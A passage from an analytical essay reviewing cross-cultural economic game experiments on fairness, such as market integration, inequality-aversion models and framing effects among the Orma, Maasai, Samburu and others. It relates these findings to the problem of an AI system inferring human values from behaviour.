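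Hruschka and Henrich (2013), in *Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism*, add research on children aged 3 to 14 in six societies. The children's social behavior developed differently from one society to another. Learned norms would produce this pattern, but so would many other differences between the societies.

Hruschka and Henrich also state that people in markets adopt norms of fairness and that markets spread more successfully where such norms already exist. If both are true, a correlation between markets and fairness cannot show how much a new market would increase fairness.

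### Other explanations

Wealth explains the link between market integration and generosity rather poorly, although people in market societies tend to be richer and may find it easier to be generous. Exchange rates can misstate what money is worth in a remote village, so Henrich and colleagues recalculated incomes in sugar, salt, rice, cooking oil and batteries at local prices. The estimated association between market integration and all offers hardly changed. Players who were wealthy relative to others in their own society gave less in the dictator game.

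The analysis controls for schooling only within each population, because a year of school means different things in Fiji and Missouri. It therefore cannot rule out that populations with more schooling give more, but the published averages make this unlikely. The Orma players had no schooling and gave 42 percent, while the Gusii averaged 12 years and gave 33 percent. Across the fifteen populations, the correlation between mean schooling and mean dictator offers is only about 0.14.

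*Other institutions.* Roads, courts, police and newspapers often arrive with markets. Henrich and colleagues expect their food measure to reflect some of these too, such as the strength of the rule of law. Hruschka and Henrich discuss two theories that would predict a similar pattern without market norms. One is that people who can rely on public services and safety nets have less need to favor relatives and friends. The other is that contact with the wider world through mass media makes outsiders seem less foreign. Fifteen populations are too few to separate these influences.

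People who have never dealt with an anonymous stranger may not know how to treat one in a game. Tracer (2004), in *Market Integration, Reciprocity and Fairness in Rural Papua New Guinea*, compared two villages and found some sign that markets mattered, but local beliefs about reciprocity and debt, and unfamiliarity with impersonal transactions, appeared to matter just as much. Unfamiliarity with money is a weaker explanation. *Money, Food, and Daily Life Objects Are Similarly Shared*, a study of dictator games among 109 Tsimane and a group of Poles, reports in its title that the kind of good made little difference. If the Tsimane gave little only because cash confused them, they should have shared food noticeably more generously.

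Players may have given more because they doubted that their choices were anonymous. Villagers generally gave less than city people, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they suspected that their neighbors would hear of their choices. A wish to impress the experimenter is harder to rule out. The researchers ran dictator games in four populations using a procedure that kept even them from learning who had given what. This made no measurable difference among the Orma and the Samburu, but it had some effect among the Sanquianga and a modest one among adults in Missouri. Henrich and colleagues point out that researchers from the players' own country ran the games in these last two places, while outsiders ran almost all the rest. They find this reassuring about their results. But the Sanquianga and the Missourians also made the highest dictator offers in the table, at 47 percent each.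 If they gave part of that to impress a researcher from their own country, the difference between market and non-market societies is smaller than it looks.

*Games that suit market societies.* An anonymous, one-time deal in cash is much more like a purchase than like sharing a hunted animal. Henrich and colleagues agree and see this as an advantage, because they wanted to measure norms for dealing with strangers. Their results therefore do not show that the Hadza care less about fairness in general. A Hadza player who gave an anonymous partner a quarter of the cash may still follow strict rules for dividing meat in camp.

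*Measurement in the Ultimatum and Dictator Games* goes further and rejects the use of the two games to measure prosociality, meaning behavior that benefits others. It also questions whether standardized games can work as "social thermometers" across cultures. Twenty degrees is the same temperature in Lima and Los Angeles, but a gift of 26 percent may be stingy in one place and, in another, generous to someone the giver owes nothing.

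### Comparisons within one people

Many of these rival explanations would be weaker if people who share a language, a history and a government still made different offers depending on their exposure to markets. The second project tested this at the sites with household data. Henrich and colleagues separated each community's average market integration from each household's distance above or below that average, and only the community average predicted offers. This fits a theory of shared norms, because a villager who grows his own food still lives among people who trade. But some other feature of the community could also explain the result. The test could also have missed a household effect, because a one-day food diary is a noisy measure of a single household's market integration.

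Shakti Lamba and Ruth Mace, anthropologists at University College London, questioned whether peoples are the right unit of comparison. They studied the Pahari Korwa of central India, whom Hazlitt's *The Imaginary Standard of Fairness* describes as relatively isolated and still dependent on hunting and gathering. In 2011 they reported that Pahari Korwa villages differed in how much they contributed to a public goods game and in how they divided salt, which is valued there. They attributed the differences to demography and ecology.

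For a second study, published in 2013, Lamba and Mace played the ultimatum game with 340 people in 21 villages for 100 rupees, about two days' earnings, according to The Dish's *What's Fair Is Fair* (2014). Offers differed from village to village, and proposers did not offer more where responders demanded more. Neither result would be expected if the Korwa had a single norm of fairness.

Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied to the 2011 study in *Culture does account for variation in game behavior* (2012). Differences between Korwa villages accounted for about 4 percent of the variation in the games played for money, which Lamba and Mace had called comparable to the 12 percent between societies in the first project. The reply rejects that comparison and cites the second project, where 23.5 percent of the variation in ultimatum game offers was between peoples and 3 percent was between communities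 of the same people. In the dictator game, the figures were 10.5 and 4.5 percent.

The reply is convincing about the size of the differences, at least for the ultimatum game. It is also right that Lamba and Mace found no explanation that worked across their own experiments, despite testing dozens of variables, including age, number of siblings and place in the social network. The reply adds that people who share a norm may behave differently when their conditions differ. This is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because uniform behavior across villages would support shared norms while varied behavior would not count against them. Neither side measured markets among the Korwa, so the dispute bears only indirectly on the market hypothesis. On either account, most of the variation was between members of the same community, about 74 percent in ultimatum offers and 85 percent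 in dictator offers.

Devesh Rustagi and colleagues, cited by Hruschka and Henrich, addressed the worry that fair-minded people move toward markets and stingy people stay away. They studied 57 Ethiopian communities where customary rights tie people to their land. Because people there cannot easily relocate, migration is unlikely to explain the link between markets and prosocial behavior toward anonymous others. Another kind of selection could still explain it, since traders may have set up markets near people who already had a reputation for honest dealing.

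In *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making* (2023), Gustav Agneman and Esther Chevrot-Bianco describe experiments with 543 people in 13 villages in Greenland, where some residents live from the market and others largely from hunting and fishing. Players could break a rule to gain at someone else's expense. Those who took part in the market behaved more honestly toward anonymous people and treated strangers and fellow villagers much alike, while the others behaved better toward fellow villagers than toward strangers. Because the study compares people within the same village, differences in roads, courts and local history cannot explain the result. But people choose how to make a living, and honest people may do better in paid jobs, so honesty may lead to market work rather than result from it.

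The Greenland result is hard to reconcile with the second project, where a household's own market dependence did not help predict sharing once its community's was taken into account. Perhaps how people earn a living matters more than how much of their food they buy, or perhaps honesty and sharing respond to different things.

In *Market Exposure and Human Morality* (2023), the economist Benjamin Enke studied a much larger sample, the folklore of 943 preindustrial groups. Groups that used money and traded with other communities told more stories about prosocial behavior, trust, universal moral rules, and emotions such as guilt and shame. To get closer to cause and effect, Enke compared neighboring groups and used geographic factors, such as distance from historical trade routes, that affected how much groups traded for reasons unrelated to local morals. This is probably the best evidence that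 markets influence morality rather than the reverse, provided that trade routes did not also bring missionaries, rulers or new stories. But the evidence comes from the stories people told, which may not match how they behaved.

These studies find the same general link using different methods, and the Ethiopian, Greenlandic and folklore evidence each removes a different objection. None of them observed the same people before and after a market arrived. Hruschka and Henrich consider observational data insufficient and look to field experiments to identify the mechanisms. It seems more likely than not that markets change how people treat strangers, but the size of the effect is much less certain, and the 17 points from the dictator game are a poor estimate of it.

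### Tracking a value or correcting a measurement

For a system that learns values from behavior, the reason for the correlation matters more than the correlation itself. Suppose first that markets change what people want. A village might buy 20 percent of its food when the system studies it and 70 percent a decade later, after a road is built. Based on the estimates above, its dictator offers would rise by about 8 points, and a system still using the old data would be stingier with strangers than the villagers now want to be. Using those estimates to adjust the old data instead of measuring again would be risky, because they come from comparing different societies at one time and may not describe how any one society changes.

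Now suppose that markets change only how people understand the game. Then the villagers' concern for others stayed the same, and they gave more because they had learned what an anonymous cash transaction is. A system that recorded this as growing generosity would be wrong. The system would also be wrong to infer that the Hadza value fairness less than Missourians do, and it might carry that error into matters such as the division of food, where the games are no guide.

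The theory of Henrich and colleagues implies that people acquire a real motive to treat strangers fairly, while their dealings with relatives and neighbors stay largely unchanged. A reward function with a single weight on other people's money cannot express this difference. It would need separate weights for different relationships, and games between anonymous players provide data only on the weight for strangers.

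To test whether a market gives people a new norm for treating strangers or just teaches them to play the game, researchers could follow the same people as a market arrives. Participants would share cash with strangers and familiar goods with partners they know. If only their gifts of cash to strangers grew, and they also began to treat strangers better outside the game, a new norm would be the natural explanation. If their behavior changed only in the game, they had probably just learned how to play it.

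## One fairness parameter fitted to fifteen societies

A system that learns values from games needs a way to apply what it learned in one game to the next. Mean offers are not enough for this. Knowing that the Hadza give 26 percent as dictators does not tell us which ultimatum offers they will refuse, unless we also know why they give. In *Homo Æqualis*, Barr, Wallace and colleagues (2009) applied about the simplest theory available to the data from the second project. They supposed that everyone dislikes inequality and that societies differ only in how much, so a single number could account for offers, refusals and fines. Their fifteen groups were fourteen of the project's populations plus the Emory students, who replaced the Orma.

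### From a dictator's gift to a responder's threshold

In the model, a player's utility is the player's own money minus a penalty for unequal payoffs:

u_i = x_i − (α/n) × Σ_j (x_j − x̄)²

Here x_i is player i's payoff as a share of the stake, n is the number of players and x̄ is their average payoff. α (alpha) is the weight on equality, and a player with an α of zero cares only about money. With two players, the penalty is α/4 times the square of the gap between their payoffs.

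A dictator who gives x keeps 1 − x, which leaves a gap of 1 − 2x. Each extra cent given costs a cent and narrows the gap. Because the penalty is squared, narrowing a wide gap brings more relief than narrowing a small one, so the dictator gives until the relief from one more cent is worth exactly a cent. That happens at

x = 1/2 − 1/(2α), if α is at least 1.

With a lower α the dictator gives nothing. An α of 2 produces a gift of 25 percent, and an α of 5 a gift of 40 percent. An older model by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt penalizes the gap instead of its square. Each cent given then reduces the penalty by the same amount. The model therefore predicts that a dictator will give either nothing or half, but many real dictators give an amount in between.

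Refusing has a utility of zero, so a responder accepts any offer whose money outweighs its inequality. The lowest such offer is

x_min = 1/2 + (1 − √(1 + 2α))/(2α).

Since α is the only unknown, we can calculate it from a society's average dictator gift and use it to predict everything else. The Yasawa of Fiji and the Maragoli of Kenya both gave 35 percent on average, which implies an α of about 3.3 and a lowest acceptable ultimatum offer of about 23 percent. The lowest offer they actually accepted averaged 6 percent among the Yasawa and 30 percent among the Maragoli.

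The table applies the formulas to the averages for six groups. In the last four columns, the prediction comes before the slash and the observed average after it, in percent of the stake.

| Group | Dictator gift | Implied α | Ultimatum offer | Lowest offer accepted | Third-party game offer | Lowest offer left unfined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadza | 26 | 2.1 | 26 / 26 | 19 / 25 | 18 / 26 | 18 / 9 |
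| Tsimane | 26 | 2.1 | 26 / 27 | 19 / 7 | 18 / 20 | 18 / 4 |
| Emory students | 32 | 2.8 | 32 / 41 | 22 / 21 | 24 / 27 | 24 / 16 |
| Gusii | 33 | 2.9 | 33 / 40 | 22 / 38 | 25 / 36 | 25 / 41 |
| Yasawa | 35 | 3.3 | 35 / 40 | 23 / 6 | 28 / 27 | 27 / 7 |
| Maragoli | 35 | 3.3 | 35 / 25 | 23 / 30 | 28 / 34 | 27 / 40 |

The Hadza and the Tsimane gave the same amount as dictators and made almost exactly the predicted ultimatum offers, but the Hadza refused much more as responders. Five Hadza account for much of that difference. They refused even splits, and Barr and colleagues took their thresholds literally, at 60 to 90 percent of the stake. Without these five, the average Hadza threshold falls to about 17 percent, the figure published in 2010, which is close to the prediction. The Tsimane average is still far below the prediction.

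This arithmetic with group averages simplifies the test that Barr and colleagues ran. They allowed for sampling error and also compared individuals where the same people had played two roles. Averages can mislead because the threshold formula is curved. If half of a group would give 20 percent as dictators and the other half would give 50, the average gift is 35 percent. Applying the formula to that average gives a threshold of 23 percent, but the average threshold should be about 34. Allowing for differences within groups would generally raise the predictions, which would make the Yasawa results even harder to explain.

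### Offers fit better than refusals

The model does well on offers. Across the fifteen groups, mean ultimatum offers rise about one for one with mean dictator gifts, as the model predicts for gifts above about 17 percent. In the fourteen groups where the same people made both offers, those who had given more than 10 percent as dictators offered about the same amount as ultimatum proposers. Those who had given 10 percent or nothing raised their offers by 23 points, to about 29 percent. So the extra amount that proposers offer for fear of refusal comes mostly from about one player in seven. (Part of that rise would happen anyway, since people who happen to give unusually little in one game tend to give more in the next.)

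The model also suggests why offers drop, oddly, when an observer can fine the divider. The observer starts with half the stake, which equals the average payoff, so adding the observer lowers the group's average inequality for any given split. A divider who dislikes inequality can then keep more without feeling worse about it. For the Emory students, the formulas predict that offers fall from 32 to 24 percent, and the actual offers fell to 27 percent. But the explanation depends on giving every player's payoff the same weight, a choice that Barr and colleagues call arbitrary.

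Good predictions of offers are weak evidence for inequality aversion in particular, because people who follow a fixed sharing rule or want to look consistent to the experimenter would also make similar offers in both games.

The model mostly fails on refusals, which are a harder test because a responder has to give up money to prevent inequality. Barr and colleagues found no apparent relationship between a society's dictator gifts and its lowest acceptable offers. The correlation is about 0.05 when calculated from their published averages.

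They nevertheless report that the predicted thresholds are statistically compatible with the data in twelve of the fifteen groups, including the Yasawa. That test was probably too lenient. The figures they label standard errors must be standard deviations, since an average of 31 offers between 0 and 100 percent cannot have a standard error of 25 points. If the test used these figures, it greatly overstated the uncertainty in the averages. By the usual calculation, the Yasawa threshold is more than five standard errors below the prediction.

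Refusals of very large offers fit the model better. Someone with an α above 4, who would give more than 37.5 percent in the dictator game, should dislike inequality enough to reject a split that favors him too much. These refusals cluster in the societies where people gave generously in the dictator game. The model predicts that responders in Accra will accept at most 87 percent of the stake, and the observed average was 88 percent.

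For the Au the corresponding figures are 90 and 93 percent, but anthropologists had already attributed such refusals to the debt that comes with a large gift. An AI system would act differently depending on which explanation it accepted. If it offered an unusually large sum to an Au villager who dislikes inequality, the villager might still object, while one who fears debts could accept happily, since the system will not ask for a favor in return. The system cannot tell from the refusals alone which kind of villager it is dealing with.

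Even where the model fits, it gives an imprecise estimate of α. A dictator gift of 26 percent implies an α of 2.1, and the 47 percent given in rural Missouri implies 16.7. Only fifteen people played dictator there. If they had given 44 percent, α would be 8.3, and at 50 percent it would be infinite. A group that nearly always splits evenly cares about equality, or acts as if it does, but we can learn little from its offers about how much money it would give up for more equality.

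### Vengeance, reputation and a long session

Barr and colleagues' verdict is largely favorable. They conclude that inequality aversion is the main motive in the three games, and that differences in how much people value equality explain much of the variation between and within societies. They also discuss several failures at length.

In most societies, people refused offers and fined less than the model predicts. A dislike of destroying money could explain this, but the Gusii of Kenya refused and fined more than predicted, and it seems unlikely that they enjoy destroying money. Uncertainty about the offer cannot explain the differences, because responders and observers stated in advance what they would do for each possible offer. Barr and colleagues therefore suggest that people in most societies dislike vengeance, while the Gusii have a taste for it. The researchers knew of such a dislike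 among the Yasawa but had no data on the other societies. Their suggestion may be right, but a second parameter that can be positive or negative in any society could fit almost any threshold.

If everyone in a society has the same fairness parameter α and knows that the others share it, nobody should make an offer that leads to a refusal or a fine. When Barr and colleagues matched every offer with every possible responder or observer in the same society, 14 percent of the pairings ended in refusal and 30 percent in a fine. They expect that a model would do better if α varied among players and players did not know each other's α.

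Some players seem to have considered how others would see their choices. Four Sursurunga responders rejected every offer below the whole stake and said afterwards that they had wanted "all or nothing". Their neighbors knew them as difficult people who might retaliate with sorcery if crossed. The games were anonymous, but players could later tell others what they had done. Several Shuar players said they had hoped to present their people as fair-minded.

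Maragoli players offered less in the ultimatum game than in the dictator game, although Maragoli responders were unusually demanding and about half of all possible pairings of proposer and responder would have ended in refusal. The players who lowered their offers were relatively poor and had been generous in the dictator game. The researcher who ran the games reported that the sessions were very long and that some players were angry by the time they reached the ultimatum game. The community had also just been through a severe drought, and AIDS had left almost 30 percent of the players widowed. A system that fitted α to the ultimatum offers would record the lower offers only as a weaker concern for equality.

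The favorable verdict therefore seems right for offers but too generous for the theory as a whole. A society's sharing in one game predicts its sharing in another well, but it is a poor predictor of which offers its members will reject. A system that advised Yasawa proposers based on their dictator gifts would warn them against offers of 10 or 20 percent that most responders would have accepted.

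### Fairness or precision in Zimbabwe

Barr and colleagues assumed that players always make the choice that best fits their preferences. Kohler (2013), in *More Fair Play in an Ultimatum Game after Resettlement in Zimbabwe*, dropped that assumption and estimated fairness and decision error together, using the 117 Shona games from the first project. People played in six traditional villages and fourteen that dated from a land reform in the early 1980s. In that reform, the government resettled households mostly one by one, so people came to live among strangers instead of kin.

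Kohler's utility function also subtracts a penalty, weighted by *b*, that grows with the square of the departure from an equal split. A second parameter, λ (lambda), measures how precisely players choose, like β in Boltzmann rationality. The model assumes that players know how often others will err and account for it.

The fairness parameter *b* was 14.0 for the resettled villagers and 4.4 for the traditional villagers. The precision parameter λ was 6.8 and 5.7, respectively. Only the difference in *b* was statistically significant, so Kohler concluded that the resettled villagers care more about fairness. Their mean offer was 45 percent of the stake, compared with 41 percent in the traditional villages. Kohler does not claim that resettlement made people fairer, because nobody had measured their preferences beforehand and fair-minded people may have been more likely to move.

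The results for single areas are much shakier, and Kohler's tables disagree about which of the two larger areas is which. In Mutanda, the smallest, only nine pairs of resettled villagers played. Seven proposers offered half, two offered 40 percent, and the responders accepted everything. The ten traditional pairs were more varied. Kohler fitted the following models, among others:

| Assumption | Resettled villagers | Traditional villagers |
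|---|---|---|
| Equal precision, different fairness | *b* = 37.6 | *b* = 3.9 |
| Equal fairness, different precision | λ = 100 | λ = 5.4 |

The resettled villagers either care nearly ten times as much about fairness or care exactly as much and choose far more precisely. (The value of 100 was the highest the estimation allowed.) The model with different precision fits the choices somewhat better. Kohler still suggests reading the Mutanda result as evidence of greater concern for fairness, partly because the other results support that reading. This is a reasonable use of outside information, but the nineteen games don't themselves show that the villagers care more about fairness.

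A high λ doesn't necessarily mean better judgment either. The model gives everyone in a group the same *b*, so it counts real differences between villagers as error, as Kohler acknowledges. A group whose members agree will therefore look more rational than one whose members don't. Kohler's earlier work found larger decision errors in small-scale societies than in industrialized countries. Players in the small-scale societies may have made more mistakes, or the model may have left out more of what they cared about.

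### Many goals for one set of actions

Kohler's model allows for two explanations of the choices in Mutanda because it has two parameters. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, considered what happens without such a limit. They divide a person into a reward function, which is what the person wants, and a planner, which turns wants into actions and includes all biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the actions. Even if the observer knows what the person would do in every possible situation, any reward function will fit, given a suitable planner. The proof is to choose a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behavior.

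Suppose a woman gives $4 of $10 as a dictator. All of these accounts fit:

- She has an α of 5 and chooses perfectly.
- She cares only about money but shares out of habit.
- She wants nothing, and her planner just produces a gift of $4.
- She wants to do exactly what she does, for no further reason, and chooses perfectly.
- She loves inequality as much as the first account has her dislike it, and always picks the option that is worst by her own standards.

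The natural response is to prefer the simplest account. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward, and they argue that this does not help:

1. Any pair of planner and reward that fits the behavior contains enough information to generate it. No such pair can therefore be much simpler than the behavior itself.
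2. The empty accounts, in which she wants nothing or wants whatever she does, need only a few instructions beyond the behavior. They are about as simple as a fitting account can be.
3. Reversing both the planner and the reward of any account adds almost nothing to the program. The lover of inequality who always chooses badly is therefore about as simple as the hater of inequality who chooses well.
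4. The account we would call correct must also specify which actions are mistakes and how large the mistakes are. That takes extra information, so it is probably more complex than the empty accounts.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove the second and third steps for programming languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. Someone could contrive a language in which the correct account is the shortest, but the behavior would give no reason to choose that language. The last step is a plausible conjecture. They cite an experiment in which the final digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods. A correct account would have to include the strength of this bias and explain why it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

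This ambiguity matters because an AI system uses an inferred reward to decide what to do. The first and last accounts of the dictator predict the same gift, but a system that acted for her on the last account would try to make payoffs as unequal as possible. In physics, an ambiguity of this kind would be harmless. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post by one of the paper's authors, points out that if two theories always make the same predictions, we can use either.

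Nobody seriously believes the last account, and Armstrong and Mindermann do not suggest that anyone should. People routinely judge each other's wants and mistakes and often agree, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that they can do this only because they share assumptions they could not have learned from behavior alone. In the games, the rival accounts, such as habit, debt, reputation, anger and fear of refusal, are sensible and therefore harder to dismiss than a lover of inequality with a broken planner.

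### Added assumptions, varied environments and other evidence

Armstrong and Mindermann recommend adding "normative assumptions", or beliefs about what people are likely to want and what counts as acting sensibly. Economists do something similar when they fix the reward of one action in each situation and measure the others against it. Rawat and Rust call this assumption "far from innocuous", because a wrong one can fit the observed behavior perfectly and still produce false predictions about new circumstances.

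Assumptions about what is sensible may also differ between cultures. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behavior. Barr and colleagues had to explain why the five Hadza refused even splits. They suggest that two may have made a mistake and the other three may have been showing that they bargain hard. This seems sensible, but another observer could have sorted the five differently.

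Part of the ambiguity comes from how a reward is spread over time. A man who walks to the market every morning may like the walk, the market or the money he makes there. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a result from both economics and machine learning that behavior in one environment identifies a reward only up to a term that depends on the situation a person is in. Adding a bonus for entering a situation and taking it back on leaving changes nothing the person does. But rewards that are equivalent in one environment can predict different behavior in another. If the market moved next door, for example, we could see whether the man still went for his walk.

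Rawat and Rust describe a proof that two sufficiently different environments are enough to identify a reward up to a constant. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) gives an example with two small grid worlds. A reward learned in one works in both, but a reward learned only in the other can fail when the layout changes. The choice of environments therefore matters as well as the number. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (2026) extends the idea to games, where the learner changes its own strategy so that the other player faces new incentives.

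Having people play both the dictator and the ultimatum game is a modest version of this method. Varying the environment helps a lot to separate fairness from fear of refusal, but it does not answer Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because their observer already knows how the person would act in every environment. The proofs that this method can identify a person's values work because they also assume that people choose almost optimally, usually with a particular kind of random error.

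*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts the impossibility result and proposes collecting behavior on tasks where the reward is already known. If we know what someone wants, we can learn from their actions how they plan, then use that to infer what they want in other tasks. In Rawat and Rust's example from professional tennis, researchers can fairly assume that a server wants to win the game, so they could infer from the serves what the players believe about their chances.

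Experimenters could do the same for the ultimatum game by paying proposers to predict accurately how often responders will refuse each offer. Because the money depends on accuracy, the answers would mostly reflect beliefs. According to Kohler, researchers in the Netherlands predicted the decisions of a large representative sample well by combining players' stated expectations with preferences for equality that vary from person to person. Paying for predictions is probably the most practical of the replies, though it assumes that players want the money and understand the question.

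Another option is to look inside the decision maker. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who holds a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and be calculating the odds from the cards. Or she may be in love with him, infer from his confidence that his hand is even better, and want to flatter him by letting him win. She calls in both cases, but a printout of her reasoning would show whether she had looked at the cards or at Bob. No such printout exists for people, and someone who had one would still need to work out what its symbols mean.

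### When the model of choice is wrong

The harm from a slightly wrong model of choice depends on what is wrong with it. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if a person behaves like an ideal chooser with a slightly different reward, the learned reward works in new environments about as well as the person's own behavior does, apart from the usual error from limited data. This covers someone who is slightly mistaken about the goal. It also covers someone whose choices are more or less random than the system assumes, because that difference only rescales the reward.

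Rescaling is harmless for a system that serves one person in one setting, because it leaves the order of that person's preferences unchanged, but it can distort comparisons. A system that has to weigh the wishes of two Zimbabwean villages needs to know whether one cares more about fairness or only acts on the same concern more consistently. The result also doesn't cover people who always choose the best option, because occasional inferior choices are what show how much worse the alternatives are. For example, a dictator who gives exactly half every time reveals very little about how much she would pay to avoid a split of 60 to 40.

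Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that standard methods can mistake a means for an end, as with Miriam's vaccine, and that this can severely misalign the system with the person. The four Sursurunga who demanded everything may also have been pursuing a means, turning down an even split because a fearsome reputation would help them later. A system that took refusal to be their goal would keep rejecting fair offers on their behalf even when nobody would hear about it.

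One remedy is to trust some choices less than others. Developers who train language models on people's judgments of pairs of answers usually assume the same β for every judgment. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes a lower β where bias is likely. For the Maragoli, this would mean giving less weight to offers made late in a long, angry session. This seems sensible, but it requires deciding in advance that anger obscures what people want rather than revealing it.

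The standard model of noisy choice also assumes more skill than first-time players have. Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out that a person whose errors fit the model exactly would have to know every option's value perfectly.

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) tries to infer what people overlook by modeling them as planners with limited attention. An ultimatum proposer who gives no thought to the responder's veto would make the same offer as in the dictator game. Barr and colleagues' model predicts the same behavior for anyone with a moderate dislike of inequality. Experimenters could distinguish between these explanations by reminding some proposers of the veto just before they choose. Inequality-averse proposers who had already considered the veto would not change their offers, while inattentive ones might.

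## The same game under different descriptions

When the anthropologist Jean Ensminger explained a public goods game to the Orma of Kenya, they thought they already knew it and called it *harambee*, the Swahili word for raising money in a community for a local project. They put 58 percent of their money in the pot. Cronk (2007), in *The influence of cultural framing on play in the trust game*, reports Ensminger's suggestion that this familiarity made the players more comfortable and trusting.

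The suggestion is plausible, but Ensminger had no comparison group of Orma who played without thinking of harambee. In figures collected by Gerkey (2013) in *Cooperation in Context*, the Tsimane contributed 54 percent under much the same rules, though nobody reports a similar association for them. To measure a description's effect, an experimenter has to give it to some players and not others, and keep the money the same.

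### A gift bond in a trust game

Cronk ran the same game under different descriptions in 2005 with 100 Maasai men in north-central Kenya. The Maasai word *osotua* literally means "umbilical cord", but it also refers to a bond between people who help each other in need. Ten men Cronk interviewed largely agreed on the rules. A partner asks only for what he needs, and the other gives that much if he can, and no more. The gift creates no debt, so help may go mostly in one direction for years. When the partners die, the bond passes to their children.

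Cronk used the trust game, in which the first player can send any part of his money to the second. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the second player then returns as much as he likes. Each man started with 100 shillings, about a day's wage. Half of the 50 pairs heard one extra sentence, "This is an osotua game."

With that sentence, first players sent 31 percent of their money instead of 38 percent, and second players returned 25.5 percent instead of 32.5 percent of what they held. First players also expected less back, 64 shillings instead of 90.

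The men who heard osotua mentioned seem to have been playing by different rules, so Cronk thinks it would be a mistake to conclude that the mention made them less trusting. Without the sentence, men who sent more expected more in return, as investors would. With it, second players returned a larger share to men who had sent less, which makes sense if they took a small transfer as a sign of need.

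The evidence for this is thin. Cronk used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction and so reach significance more easily. With ordinary two-tailed tests and all the players included, the drops in sending, returning and expecting would each miss the usual threshold. The correlation between what the first player sent and the share the second returned was −0.42 with the sentence and −0.04 without it. With 25 games in each version, a standard test shows that chance alone would produce a gap this large about 17 percent of the time. The versions also differed in time of day, because the men without the sentence always played before the men with it. Cronk's reading fits what the men said about osotua, but a larger experiment would have to confirm it.

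### State farms and collectives in Kamchatka

Gerkey ran public goods games with 70 people in two villages of salmon fishers and reindeer herders in Kamchatka, in the Russian Far East. Each player received 200 rubles, about half a day's wage, and could contribute to a pot that the experimenter doubled and shared among four players. Some players contributed to a "group fund". Others contributed to a "sovkhoz fund", named after the Soviet state farms, or to an "obshchina fund", named after the community collectives that appeared after the Soviet Union fell. Gerkey expected the familiar names to raise contributions.

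Naming the fund lowered contributions. Players gave 97.4 percent of their money to the group fund, 87.5 percent to the sovkhoz fund and 83.2 percent to the obshchina fund. Contributions had little room to rise as predicted, since only two of the 23 players in the unnamed version kept any money. The first drop was barely statistically significant, and the second narrowly missed significance.

Gerkey thinks the names changed how people used their expectations of others. In the unnamed game, nearly everyone gave everything, whatever they thought others would do, but in the named games some people matched their contributions to what they expected of others, perhaps because they remembered collectives that had failed to reward their members. In a comment printed with the article, the economist Abigail Barr accepts that the pattern exists but points out that it depends on the decisions of 13 people.

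The order of play is another problem. In each village the unnamed game came first, the sovkhoz game second and the obshchina game third, and contributions fell from each game to the next. People who played later had waited longer. Gerkey had assistants make sure nobody discussed the game in the meantime, but boredom or impatience could still have made the later players less generous.

The interviews suggest that the same name can raise some people's contributions and lower others'. Marina, a retired schoolteacher, said she gave everything because she hoped the sovkhoz would recover. By her account, its herd had shrunk from 20,000 reindeer to around 3,000. Artur, who also played the sovkhoz version, kept 50 rubles in case others gave nothing. He said this was because the groups were random, not because of the sovkhoz, but Gerkey thinks the word may have made him more cautious. If so, the change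 in the average contribution understates the name's effect on individuals.

### Food, gifts and fines among the Samburu

The anthropologist Carolyn Lesorogol had some Samburu people in northern Kenya play a standard dictator game and others play a version about sharing food. As Gerkey summarizes her 2007 results, players in the food version kept closely to Samburu norms for sharing food, while gifts in the standard game varied more between players. We would expect this if people have firm rules for familiar situations and have to improvise in unfamiliar ones.

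Lesorogol (2014) describes the improvising in more detail in *Gifts or Entitlements*. The 31 Samburu who decided the split in a 2003 dictator game gave between nothing and 90 percent of the stake, and the amounts barely correlated (−0.09) with what they offered minutes later in the ultimatum game. Lesorogol suspects that they disagreed about who owned the money. The instructions assigned it to the pair, but one player decided how to divide it. Players who thought it belonged to the decider could see any offer as a gift and a small one as acceptable, while those who thought it belonged to both would see the other player as entitled to about half.

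This could also explain a difference in punishment. Only 32 percent of responders would refuse an ultimatum offer of nothing, though refusing cost them nothing. Yet 93 percent of observers in the third-party game would pay 10 shillings to fine a divider who gave nothing. Lesorogol explains that Samburu rarely refuse gifts, but councils of elders regularly fine people for breaking rules, so an observer with the power to fine was in a familiar role.

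Lesorogol offered this possible explanation after the results were in. She held no interviews after the third-party game, though they might have tested it. But if the explanation is right, a system that inferred from the refusals that the Samburu tolerate unfairness would be badly wrong, and the third-party game would show the error.

### The Ik with and without a famine

The Ik farm, keep bees, hunt and gather in the mountains of northeastern Uganda. They were once famous for selfishness. The anthropologist Colin Turnbull worked among them from 1964 to 1967 and described them in *The Mountain People* (1972) as "the loveless people", who abandoned even their children. He thought their culture had become selfish as an adaptation to scarcity. He proposed forcibly moving them to distant parts of Uganda in groups of about ten, so that the culture would disappear.

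The book became a popular success and the basis of a play. But Turnbull was watching a famine, as Townsend, Aktipis and colleagues (2020) point out in *Generosity among the Ik of Uganda*. Drought in 1965 and 1966 left people exhausted, and several children and elders Turnbull knew died. When the linguist Bernd Heine visited in 1983, he found so little of what Turnbull had described that he sometimes felt he was dealing with a different people.

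Cathryn Townsend, who did most of the later fieldwork, saw households share food, water, beer, clothing and money daily. The Ik have a saying, *tomora maráŋ*, "it's good to share". They usually define sharing as giving to someone in need, and they consider sharing especially important in the dry season, when their stores run out. Many also believe that earth spirits called *kíʝáwika* bring trouble to people who don't share.

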